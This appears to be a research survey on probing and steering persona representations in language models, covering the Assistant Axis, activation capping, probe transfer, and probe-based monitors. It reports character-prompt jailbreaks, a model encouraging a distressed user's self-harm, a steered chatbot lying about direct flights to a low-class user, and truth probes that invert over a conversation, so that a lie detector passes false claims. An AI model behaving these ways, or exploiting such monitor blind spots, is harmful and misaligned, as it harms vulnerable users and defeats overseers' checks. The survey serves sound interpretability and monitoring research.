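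In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along the same kind of directions in other political tasks. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people would vote. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. This matters for reading a demonstrator because voting is part of a person's behaviour, and a direction that makes a model sound conservative does not necessarily make it vote as a particular conservative would.

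### How well models imitate individual writers

A model imitates one person rather than another only if it would write differently for each. If it gives two authors the same generic voice, a probe might still distinguish the two prompts, but only by detecting the names or writing samples in them. The accuracy of the imitation therefore limits how precisely anyone can identify whom the model is imitating.

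Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, measured how accurately language models imitate the writing styles of 400 ordinary authors. They gave six models five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, and asked the models to write the sixth in the author's style. Classifiers trained on human writing then predicted whether the model's text and the original had the same author. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

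| Judged to have the same author | News articles | Emails | Online forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With five writing samples | 95–97% | 96–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |
| With the summary only | 93–94% | 85–86% | 49–57% | 8–10% |

The models scored nearly as high on news without samples of the journalist's writing as with them, so the classifiers must have relied mostly on subject matter or news conventions. The samples helped more with emails, raising the score by about ten points. In blogs, where personal style varies most, even the best model failed about four times out of five. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Wang and colleagues note that the models often fell back on an average, generic tone, as one would expect from a predictor that blends many authors.

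More recent models had similar trouble. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model received three reviews by one person and had to review a different type of product in that person's style. A separate network, trained to recognise authors, placed every text in a space where texts by the same person lie close together. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the real reviews was below the threshold that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.

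Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The threshold was generous. Gupta and Ishihara had selected reviewers with an unusually consistent style, whose own reviews were only half as far apart as the threshold allowed.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews copied 743 sentences verbatim from the samples, whereas two sets of reviews by the same humans shared 58 sentences. The more detailed prompt forbade copying, but Gemini still repeated 690 sentences. A model can copy a sentence like "And THAT is all that matters to me" from its prompt without representing the reviewer's style.

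These results apply to ordinary people for whom the model has only a few writing samples. Both papers note that famous authors are easier to imitate because the training data contain far more of their writing, and that fine-tuning a model on one person's texts also helps. For most people, though, a prompted model probably captures little beyond the type of writer they are, so a probe could at best recover that type.

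### Computing a persona vector

Researchers study character types directly by asking a model to display a trait and looking for the direction in its activations that represents it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these directions as persona vectors in 2025. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues adapted the method to hundreds of traits and roles in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

Suppose that the trait is impoliteness. A language model first writes five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to be harsh and another to stay polite. It also writes 40 questions that could bring out the trait without mentioning it, and a scoring guide. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model then scores each reply for impoliteness, from 0 to 100, so that the experimenter can discard replies that ignored the instruction. The persona vector at a given layer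 is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{impolite}} - \bar h_{\text{polite}}.$$

Both sets answer the same questions, so the topics largely cancel out. To measure the trait in a new reply, the experimenter projects the reply's activations $h$ onto the vector $v$, which gives $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. A higher value means the activations are more like those of the impolite replies. Karvonen computed the skill vector for chess the same way, except the strong and weak players were real people and the network's input did not identify them.

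Base models don't follow instructions, so they need a different prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a character called Alex as cruel in one version and kind in the other, and has the model complete a sentence beginning "If Alex". The vector comes from the contrast between two descriptions instead of two commands. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the list of traits to 53, including some that matter only in particular jobs, such as a clinician's or a primary-school teacher's.

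For fictional characters, human ratings provide some outside ground truth. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a public questionnaire in which volunteers gave tens of millions of ratings to thousands of characters, on more than 380 scales. Much of the variation among the models' trait representations fell along two directions, which the paper identifies with social warmth and intellectual competence. The overall structure matched the one recovered from the human ratings. This is good evidence that models organise traits much as people do, but it doesn't show that a model correctly infers the traits of an unnamed author.

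A reading averaged over a finished reply is also of limited use, because a person could read the reply and notice that it is rude. A reading that predicts behaviour before it happens is more informative. Lu and colleagues tested whether a reading can do this as part of a larger study of the character that chatbots play by default.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, ranging from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, with five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge sorted the replies by whether the model had fully taken on the role, had shown some of its features while still identifying as an AI, or had not played it. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the replies, separately for full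 and partial role-play. Dropping cases with too few replies left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, so hundreds of roles differ mainly in a few ways. But a shared direction can't identify a role on its own, and the remaining 30% of the variation could contain much of what distinguishes similar roles.

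The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 between any two. Characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end, and occupations such as evaluator and consultant were at the other. The Assistant, the models' default character, lay beyond nearly all the roles at one end of this component but somewhere in the middle of the next nine.

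Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. It is a persona vector that contrasts the Assistant with playing some other character. The axis was similar to the first component, but its definition doesn't depend on that component having the same meaning in every model.

In 18,777 replies to real users' messages, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the replies' subject matter and sentence structure, which may also explain some of the variation within persona space. For instance, a reply full of code might score as "systematic" because of its subject, even if the character giving it hasn't changed. A reading along these directions therefore mixes persona with other properties of the text.

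### Does the axis come from predicting human text?

The axis could come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, rather than from learning to predict many authors. To check this, Lu and colleagues fed replies written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma to the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The vectors for each role had similarities above 0.99.

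But both networks were reading the same text, which already showed which role was being played. The comparison shows that the base model represents finished replies by a pirate or a consultant much as the other network does, but not that it would have adopted those roles itself. The figure of 0.99 may also exaggerate the match, because activations usually have a large component in common regardless of the text. Unless one subtracts this component first, even vectors for different roles can be very similar.

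The steering results are better evidence about the base models' behaviour. Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the corresponding base models as those models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious purposes less often. Before the models learned to be chatbots, the axis already meant something closer to "helpful professional" than to "AI". This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which later training selects the Assistant from characters the model has already learned.

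Steering the chatbots away from the Assistant had the opposite effect. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With moderate steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience, and with stronger steering, it claimed to pray to the god of the code. All three models adopted other identities more often as the steering increased, although Gemma tended towards non-human ones and Qwen towards human ones.

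The axis also affects whether models comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply, such as an extremist. These produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. As a countermeasure, they set a minimum $\tau$ for the reading along the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1:

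$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the reading is above the minimum $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is 3 units below, the edit adds 3 units of $v$ to bring it back up to $\tau$. Applying this activation capping to several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The model could still play the character, but it often gave a harmless answer or refused. The reading is therefore connected to behaviour, at least for the coarse distinction between the Assistant and anything else.

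### Persona drift over a conversation

A model can also leave its default character without being told to. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The reading stayed in the Assistant's normal range in conversations about coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether the AI is conscious. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. The reading slowly fell, and Llama eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. With activation capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

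Lu and colleagues found that the reading depended mainly on the user's latest message. They summarised each message with a small separate language model and used a linear regression on the summaries to predict the reading during the reply. The regression had an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but it explained only about 10% of the *change* from one reply to the next. If the reading measured an inference about a lasting character, it should depend on the whole conversation, as the ideal belief about a chess player depends on all the moves so far.

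This regression also serves as an input-only baseline, since it predicted more than half of the variation in the reading from the user's latest message alone. The axis may therefore largely measure what kind of reply that message calls for. However, messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones. Ending very different conversations with the same neutral question and comparing the readings could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier ones.

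One case study by Lu and colleagues comes close to this test. They told Qwen to play a broker who sells insider information, and the reading dropped at once. It dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked how to do research. After enough research questions, the reading returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had complied with every earlier unethical request. The original instruction was still in the conversation, so the reading matched the model's current behaviour better than the instruction.

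Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts its later behaviour. They started 2,750 conversations with Qwen and the other models by assigning a role and asking a harmless question. They measured the position during the reply, then continued each conversation with 440 different harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied afterwards, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The position therefore explains roughly a quarter or less of the variation between conversations.

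Part of the reason is that distance from the Assistant doesn't identify the character that has replaced it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector has the same limitation. Replies near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones, so the axis is more useful for confirming the default character than for identifying another.

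Characters assigned by a prompt often drift back towards the Assistant. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 paper, attributes this to a competition inside the network, in which the character is represented too weakly to overcome the default. It describes three stages: the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns the intention into words. Strengthening the character's signal while the model wrote kept it in character longer. If this account is right, a probe on the middle stage could still detect a requested character, such as a pirate, while the model talks like an assistant. Correctly reading the persona from the activations would therefore not always predict the style of the reply.

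### Which layers represent a persona

Studies differ on which layers work best. Kim and colleagues could read ideology best around the middle of the network. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, found the clearest separation between personas in the final third of the layers. They gave three models statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" and compared those that fit a persona with those that don't. The 14 personas covered personality traits, political views and ethical theories.

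Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured separation. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last one. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer with depth, and distances grow even if the groups become no easier to distinguish. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and so doesn't depend on scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. The last layers may still separate the groups best, but by much less than the raw distances imply.

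Cintas and colleagues also searched Llama 3's last layer for the activations that best identified each persona. The five ethical theories shared 17.6% of the layer's activations, and at most 1.4% were unique to any one theory. The four political views shared 9.4%, and between 2.1% and 5.5% were unique to each view. Political views therefore look easier to distinguish than ethical ones. The models only read the statements, so the result concerns how they represent opinions in text, not how they represent a character they are about to imitate.

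Lu and colleagues' activation capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. As a fraction of model depth, these layers are as deep as those where Kim and colleagues' steering no longer had any effect. The two interventions differ in many respects, including what they change, so it is unclear whether the Assistant Axis takes effect later than ideology does. An experimenter steering a new model has to search for the right layers again.

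### The shape of persona space

Comparing two activations seems like an easy way to check whether a model is playing the same character in both. The usual measure is cosine similarity. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, show that it can miss most of what a linear probe finds. They had three models play 30 hand-written characters in 600 conversations per model, and recorded the activations just before each reply. They then tried to recognise the characters in several ways, scoring each by its average AUROC for one character against the other 29:

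| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| The same, within ten directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| The same, within the ten largest PCA components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

In Qwen, the activations most similar to a given one belonged to the same character barely more often than chance. Information about the character lay in directions that account for little of the total variation, while the largest components presumably reflect the topic and wording of the conversation. Comparing activations along only ten directions taken from the probe recovered much of the difference, while using only the ten largest PCA components made things slightly worse.

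Lu and colleagues found meaningful roles in the largest components, but they averaged over up to 1,200 replies before applying PCA, which cancelled out most differences in topic. Sun and colleagues compared single moments in a conversation, as anyone monitoring a model would have to. Both results can be true, because a direction that shows up clearly in averages can be hard to find in one reply.

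Most persona vectors rely on straight-line distances, which may also be too simple. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected activations for about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters. They estimate that the personas lie on a curved surface and vary in 15 to 23 dimensions, well above the five in psychology's most common personality model. A straight line between two personas can therefore pass through regions that contain no personas, just as a straight line between London and Sydney passes through the Earth.

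Xu and colleagues tested whether distance along the surface predicts behaviour better than straight-line distance. They gave each persona situational questions and formed sets of three in which the first persona behaved much more like the second than like the third. A distance measure was right if it also placed the first persona's activations closer to the second's. In Llama, straight-line distance was right in 62.1% of cases and distance along the surface in 68.2%. The other two models showed similar gains, so the curvature seems to matter. But guessing would be right half the time, and the sets were easy cases, chosen for their large differences in behaviour. Even the better measure was wrong in almost a third of them, so two personas can be close together in activation space and still act quite differently.

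### The prompt already names the persona

The input usually names the person or character the model should imitate, as in the Alice and Bob experiments, so a probe that detects a pirate may be responding to the instruction rather than to an inference about the speaker. Testing on new names doesn't solve this, because the probe may detect facts the model retrieves about any named person, such as their political party.

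The instruction can be separated from the character by looking at cases where the model ignores the instruction. Qwen sometimes answers as itself when told to be a debugger, and a reading of the current character should then indicate the Assistant. Lu and colleagues already have suitable data because they sorted replies to the same instructions into full and partial role-play. To avoid merely detecting the reply's words, one would have to take the reading before the reply begins and test whether it predicts which kind of reply follows.

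A stricter test would give the model only the person's behaviour. For legislators, an experimenter could feed the model real speeches with the names removed and apply Kim and colleagues' probes. Each speech would end with the same neutral sentence, such as a thank-you to the chair, to distinguish an inference about the speaker from a reading of the current words. If the probe still separated liberals from conservatives on that sentence, the model would have retained information about the speaker's politics after the political words had ended. Replacing the earlier speech with a balanced report of both sides would test whether the model distinguishes holding a view from describing it.

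## Whether a reading holds when the persona, topic or conversation changes

A developer might fit a probe for deception while a chatbot plays its default assistant, then rely on that probe after a user has talked the chatbot into playing a smuggler. A transfer test checks whether the probe is still reliable in the new setting. The experimenter fits the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ in one setting, freezes them, and applies them in another. For example, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Swapping Ada's and Ben's routes would similarly test a probe of driver identity.

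Let $\Delta$ be the average activation with the property minus the average without it, measured in the new setting. The frozen probe separates the two groups by

$$w \cdot \Delta = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's direction and the new difference. At 60 degrees half of the separation is left, at 90 degrees none is, and beyond that the probe gives its high scores to the wrong group. A new setting can also shift all activations by the same vector. The probe then ranks cases as well as before, so its AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold produces too many alarms or too few. Sturgeon and colleagues saw such a shift when they moved a truth probe from plain text to text in chat format. In Llama's deeper layers the probe still ranked true statements above false ones, but the scores had a different offset.

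For some properties, the correct reading depends on the persona. For example, a probe for preferences should give different results for a saint and a sadist. But if two personas agree about most things, a probe that keeps giving the first one's preferences will seem accurate for the second. The probe therefore has to be more accurate than a baseline that assumes both personas have the same preferences.

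### A preference probe that partly carries over

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to complete. From these choices they computed a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, with higher utilities for tasks the model chose more often. They fitted a linear probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the end of the task prompt. For the default Assistant, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 for topics left out of the training data.

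Gilg and colleagues froze the probe and prompted Gemma to adopt six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The probe scored +0.24 on the evil persona. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have scored below zero, because the two personas' utilities correlated at −0.15. They also trained probes on each of the other personas. In all 42 combinations of training and test persona, the probe scored higher than it would have if it tracked only the training persona's preferences.

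Steering gave a stronger result. Adding the Assistant's preference direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other changed which task Gemma chose. Averaged over the six personas, the chance that it chose the first task rose from about 5% with strongly negative steering to about 95% with strongly positive steering. Steering could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which suggests that the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. The same method did not work on Qwen.

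The correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. For pairs of personas other than the Assistant, the frozen probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the persona Gemma was playing, and at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. The predictions therefore still matched the old persona more closely than the new one. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. An abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* for the ICML conference described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The fuller version claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

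It is less certain that probes transfer to personas created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, and found that each persona's probe worked well on that persona (0.94 for the Assistant, 0.71 for the sadist) but not on the other (−0.10 for the Assistant's probe, 0.05 for the sadist's). But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the Assistant's probe beat the simple guess for all eleven fine-tuned characters, at least when they chose the best layer for each. The two experiments used different models and different training, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

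### Personas that rearrange concepts

Other researchers compute the direction separately for each persona and compare the results. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, also from ICML 2026, did this for persona vectors. It reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona they are playing. These differences were consistent across traits and were accompanied by differences in probe performance and steering effects.

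Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied how concepts relate to one another. They told eight models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They built a separate set of 33 axes for each persona, such as good–bad and soft–hard. Each axis is the difference in activations between two opposite words, averaged over ten such pairs. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on the axes.

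In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79). Among the less obvious changes, "collective" was associated with "strong" and "successful" for the liberal persona but was almost unrelated to either for the conservative one.

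To check whether these changes resemble real political writing, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens for each side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models correlated with the differences between the language models' two personas at 0.64 on average. Research on prompted personas rarely compares activations with text that the imitated group wrote, as this study does. But the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't test whether a model can represent one conservative writer as distinct from another.

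They also tested frozen probes for truth and morality, which they had fitted on uncontroversial statements without a persona. On new uncontroversial statements, the probes remained accurate under both personas, except for one truth probe that fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. But for controversial claims that liberals tend to endorse, the ordinary linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. For controversial actions that conservatives tend to approve of, three kinds of probe gave median probabilities of "acceptable" between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

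### Whether these results conflict

Two probes can have very different weights and still give nearly the same readings. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the scores from probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ correlate at

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}.$$

Two probes can have weights at right angles and still produce strongly correlated scores. For example, if two activations vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, the scores of probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) correlate at $99/101 \approx 0.98$, because both probes depend mostly on the first activation. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found that the weights of their seven probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, although the probes partly transferred. A frozen probe can therefore still partly work when the direction changes between personas.

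Gilg and colleagues wanted a reading that changes with the persona, because preferences do, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues count such a change as a failure, because a truth monitor should give the same reading for every persona. Yet in one test the preference probe behaved like the truth probes. In Gemma, it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but 1.84 lower when the model was prompted to be a compulsive liar. Both groups seem to have found directions that partly follow what the current persona would endorse.

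Studies disagree mainly about how well readings of truth hold up when the persona changes. Mallen and colleagues could still read the correct answer while the model answered as Bob. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed a frozen truth probe's readings only slightly, although the effect differed between falsehoods the figure would have believed and those the figure would have rejected. In Kozlowski and colleagues' tests, readings also held up for ordinary facts but changed greatly for disputed claims and under instructions to lie. A probe can therefore pass a transfer test on easy facts but fail on statements that personas disagree about.

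### When "factual" reverses during a conversation

The persona can also change without a new system prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers and followed it from one exchange to the next. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question with "Yes" and with "No" as the answer. The probe read the residual stream at the answer itself. They summarised its readings with a margin,

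$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the other one. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the probe has them the wrong way round.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, and a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Because such a probe might only detect the answer the model is supposed to give, they fitted a new one on training data that included opposite-day prompts. The new probe identified factual answers with or without the instruction.

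They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe still worked on general facts, but its margin reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed as well:

| Share of Gemma's answers that were factual | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
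|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

(Philosophers may dispute what the factual answer about a model's consciousness is, which is one reason why the chakras case matters.)

The most informative test for reading a demonstrator was a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. The margin in the chakras conversation partly recovered when they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. Science-fiction stories about a civilisation inside the sun or a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversations,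 so the presence of an unusual claim in the text is apparently not enough by itself. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in one with 4 billion.

Suppose a developer uses the frozen probe as a lie detector that raises an alarm when the model's answer scores as non-factual. At the start of the conversation, a false claim about chakras would set off the alarm. By the end, the same claim would tend to pass, and a correct answer would tend to set off the alarm. Checking the probe on general facts during the conversation would not reveal the problem, because the probe still works on those. Training it on opposite day did not prevent the reversal either. But an experimenter who knows the correct answers can use the reversal as evidence about which role the model is playing.

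The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's pre-answer activations that pushed it towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same intervention pushed it towards "No" on questions about chakras, but its effect on questions about consciousness stayed roughly the same. The probes used activations at the answer instead, so this experiment doesn't test whether the direction they found affects behaviour. The tests also cover only a few conversations, and asking a factual question may change the role the model is playing.

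### Probes in persona coordinates

One response to poor transfer is to restrict what a probe can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, first found the main ways activations differ between personas, then fitted probes using only those. They aimed to keep information about the kind of character speaking and discard information about a particular dataset's topic and format.

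For deception, they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. All of them answered ten questions about situations in which someone might leave out important information. Like Lu and colleagues, Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations over each persona's replies, here at layer 14, and applied PCA to the resulting vectors, keeping the first three components $u_1, u_2, u_3$. They replaced the activation $z$ of any new reply with three numbers,

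$$(z \cdot u_1,\; z \cdot u_2,\; z \cdot u_3),$$

and trained a logistic regression on these. They built coordinates for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the same way, from five sycophantic personas and five blunt ones. The first coordinate cleanly separated harmful from harmless personas in both cases.

They trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others, once with raw activations and once with persona coordinates:

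| Datasets | Transfer with raw activations | Change with persona coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: AILiar, Roleplaying, ConvGame, InstrDec, HarmPressureChoice | Uneven, without clear clusters | Largest gains where transfer was weak; losses on a few pairs where it was already strong |
| Sycophancy: Sycophancy Dataset, Open-Ended Sycophancy, OEQ Validation, OEQ Indirectness, OEQ Framing | Good within each of two clusters, poor between them | Gains mostly between the clusters |
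| All ten, with coordinates built from both sets of personas | Uneven | Gains on many pairs, largest where transfer was weak |

Some probes also got worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. One would expect this if raw probes rely partly on peculiarities of their training dataset, which improve their performance on that dataset but worsen it on others.

Part of the gain may come from using fewer dimensions, whatever they represent. One training set has only 84 examples, and a probe with thousands of inputs can fit so few examples in many ways that don't generalize. Mahadik and Skapars therefore tried random directions and the main directions of each dataset, but they describe the random control as one-dimensional, and the persona coordinates have three dimensions. The test sets are also small. The smallest has 22 examples, and an AUROC of 0.75 on that many has a standard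 error of about 0.11, so individual gains and losses are uncertain.

Three numbers may be enough to separate liars from honest speakers, but probably not to tell one spin doctor from another.

### The speaker and the person addressed

A probe meant to identify the persona a model is imitating can pick up another participant in the conversation instead. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately read the user. They generated conversations between a chatbot, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and a language model playing users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. At the end of each conversation, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) on the chatbot's side and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last word. The best probes were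 right 94% to 98% of the time on new conversations, and a dashboard displayed their readings to people as they chatted.

Chen and colleagues also fitted probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added words. These probes were slightly less accurate but better for steering. When the researchers steered the chatbot towards opposite kinds of user, GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the users in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards a user of low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

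The steering results show that the chatbot can use information about its user. The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that the probes do more than pick up the raw text because their accuracy rises with depth, but Karvonen's skill probes also improved with depth in untrained chess networks. GPT-4 could recover most of the labels by reading the conversations, so the probes should be compared with a classifier that sees only the text.

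None of these probes identifies the demonstrator that the chatbot is imitating. A chatbot that infers that its user is six years old doesn't start to write like a six-year-old, but it may start to write like a primary-school teacher. "The user is a child" and "the speaker is a teacher of children" then occur together in the data, and a probe trained on ordinary chats could detect either. To separate them, an experimenter needs conversations in which speaker and listener vary independently, such as a professor writing to a child, a child to a professor, a professor to another professor, and a child to another child.

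Changing the user partway through a conversation is a simpler version of this test. A later informal experiment used conversations from Chen and colleagues' dataset to fit an age probe to the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The probe was then applied to chats in which a second user took over after two messages. If the new user announced the change, the reading switched to the new age group almost at once. Otherwise it took up to two further exchanges on average. The assistant stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had labelled the probe "age of the persona" would have wrongly concluded that the persona had changed.

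The same mistake may affect readings of the Assistant Axis, since Lu and colleagues could largely predict them from the user's latest message. If the reading falls in a conversation with a distressed user, the chatbot may have left its usual character, or the axis may partly reflect the user's distress.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), they found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The current speaker is the user during the user's message and the assistant during the reply. If models store other traits in the same way, a probe fitted on users' messages would read the assistant's traits when applied to replies, even though its direction had not changed.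 An experimenter should therefore fit and test a persona probe at the same kind of position, and check that its reading doesn't change when only the listener does.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a probe that transfers perfectly can be wrong in most of its alarms if the persona it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies come from a malicious persona, and that a probe catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of all other replies. By Bayes' rule,

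$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15.$$

Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are malicious, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 585 replies it flags are malicious.

The usual test scores don't show this problem. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for malicious and harmless replies, its AUROC is about 0.98. On a test set with equal numbers of each, like those Mahadik and Skapars used, about 95% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right when 1% of replies are malicious.

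Poor transfer makes a larger share of alarms false. If the developer sets the threshold on ordinary conversations, and a role-playing app shifts the scores so that 20% of harmless replies set off the alarm, only 4% of alarms are correct. Reading the probe twice helps only if the two errors are independent. If they are, then without that shift, requiring an alarm on both readings would make 77% of alarms correct, but it would catch only 81% of the malicious replies. Two replies in the same conversation usually share a topic and a user, however, so whatever caused the first false alarm is likely to cause another.

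The probe can still be useful as a first filter. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers often use a low-compute probe to decide when to run a classifier that needs more compute. In the original example, the second classifier would examine 585 replies instead of 10,000, and those 585 would include 90 of the 100 malicious ones.
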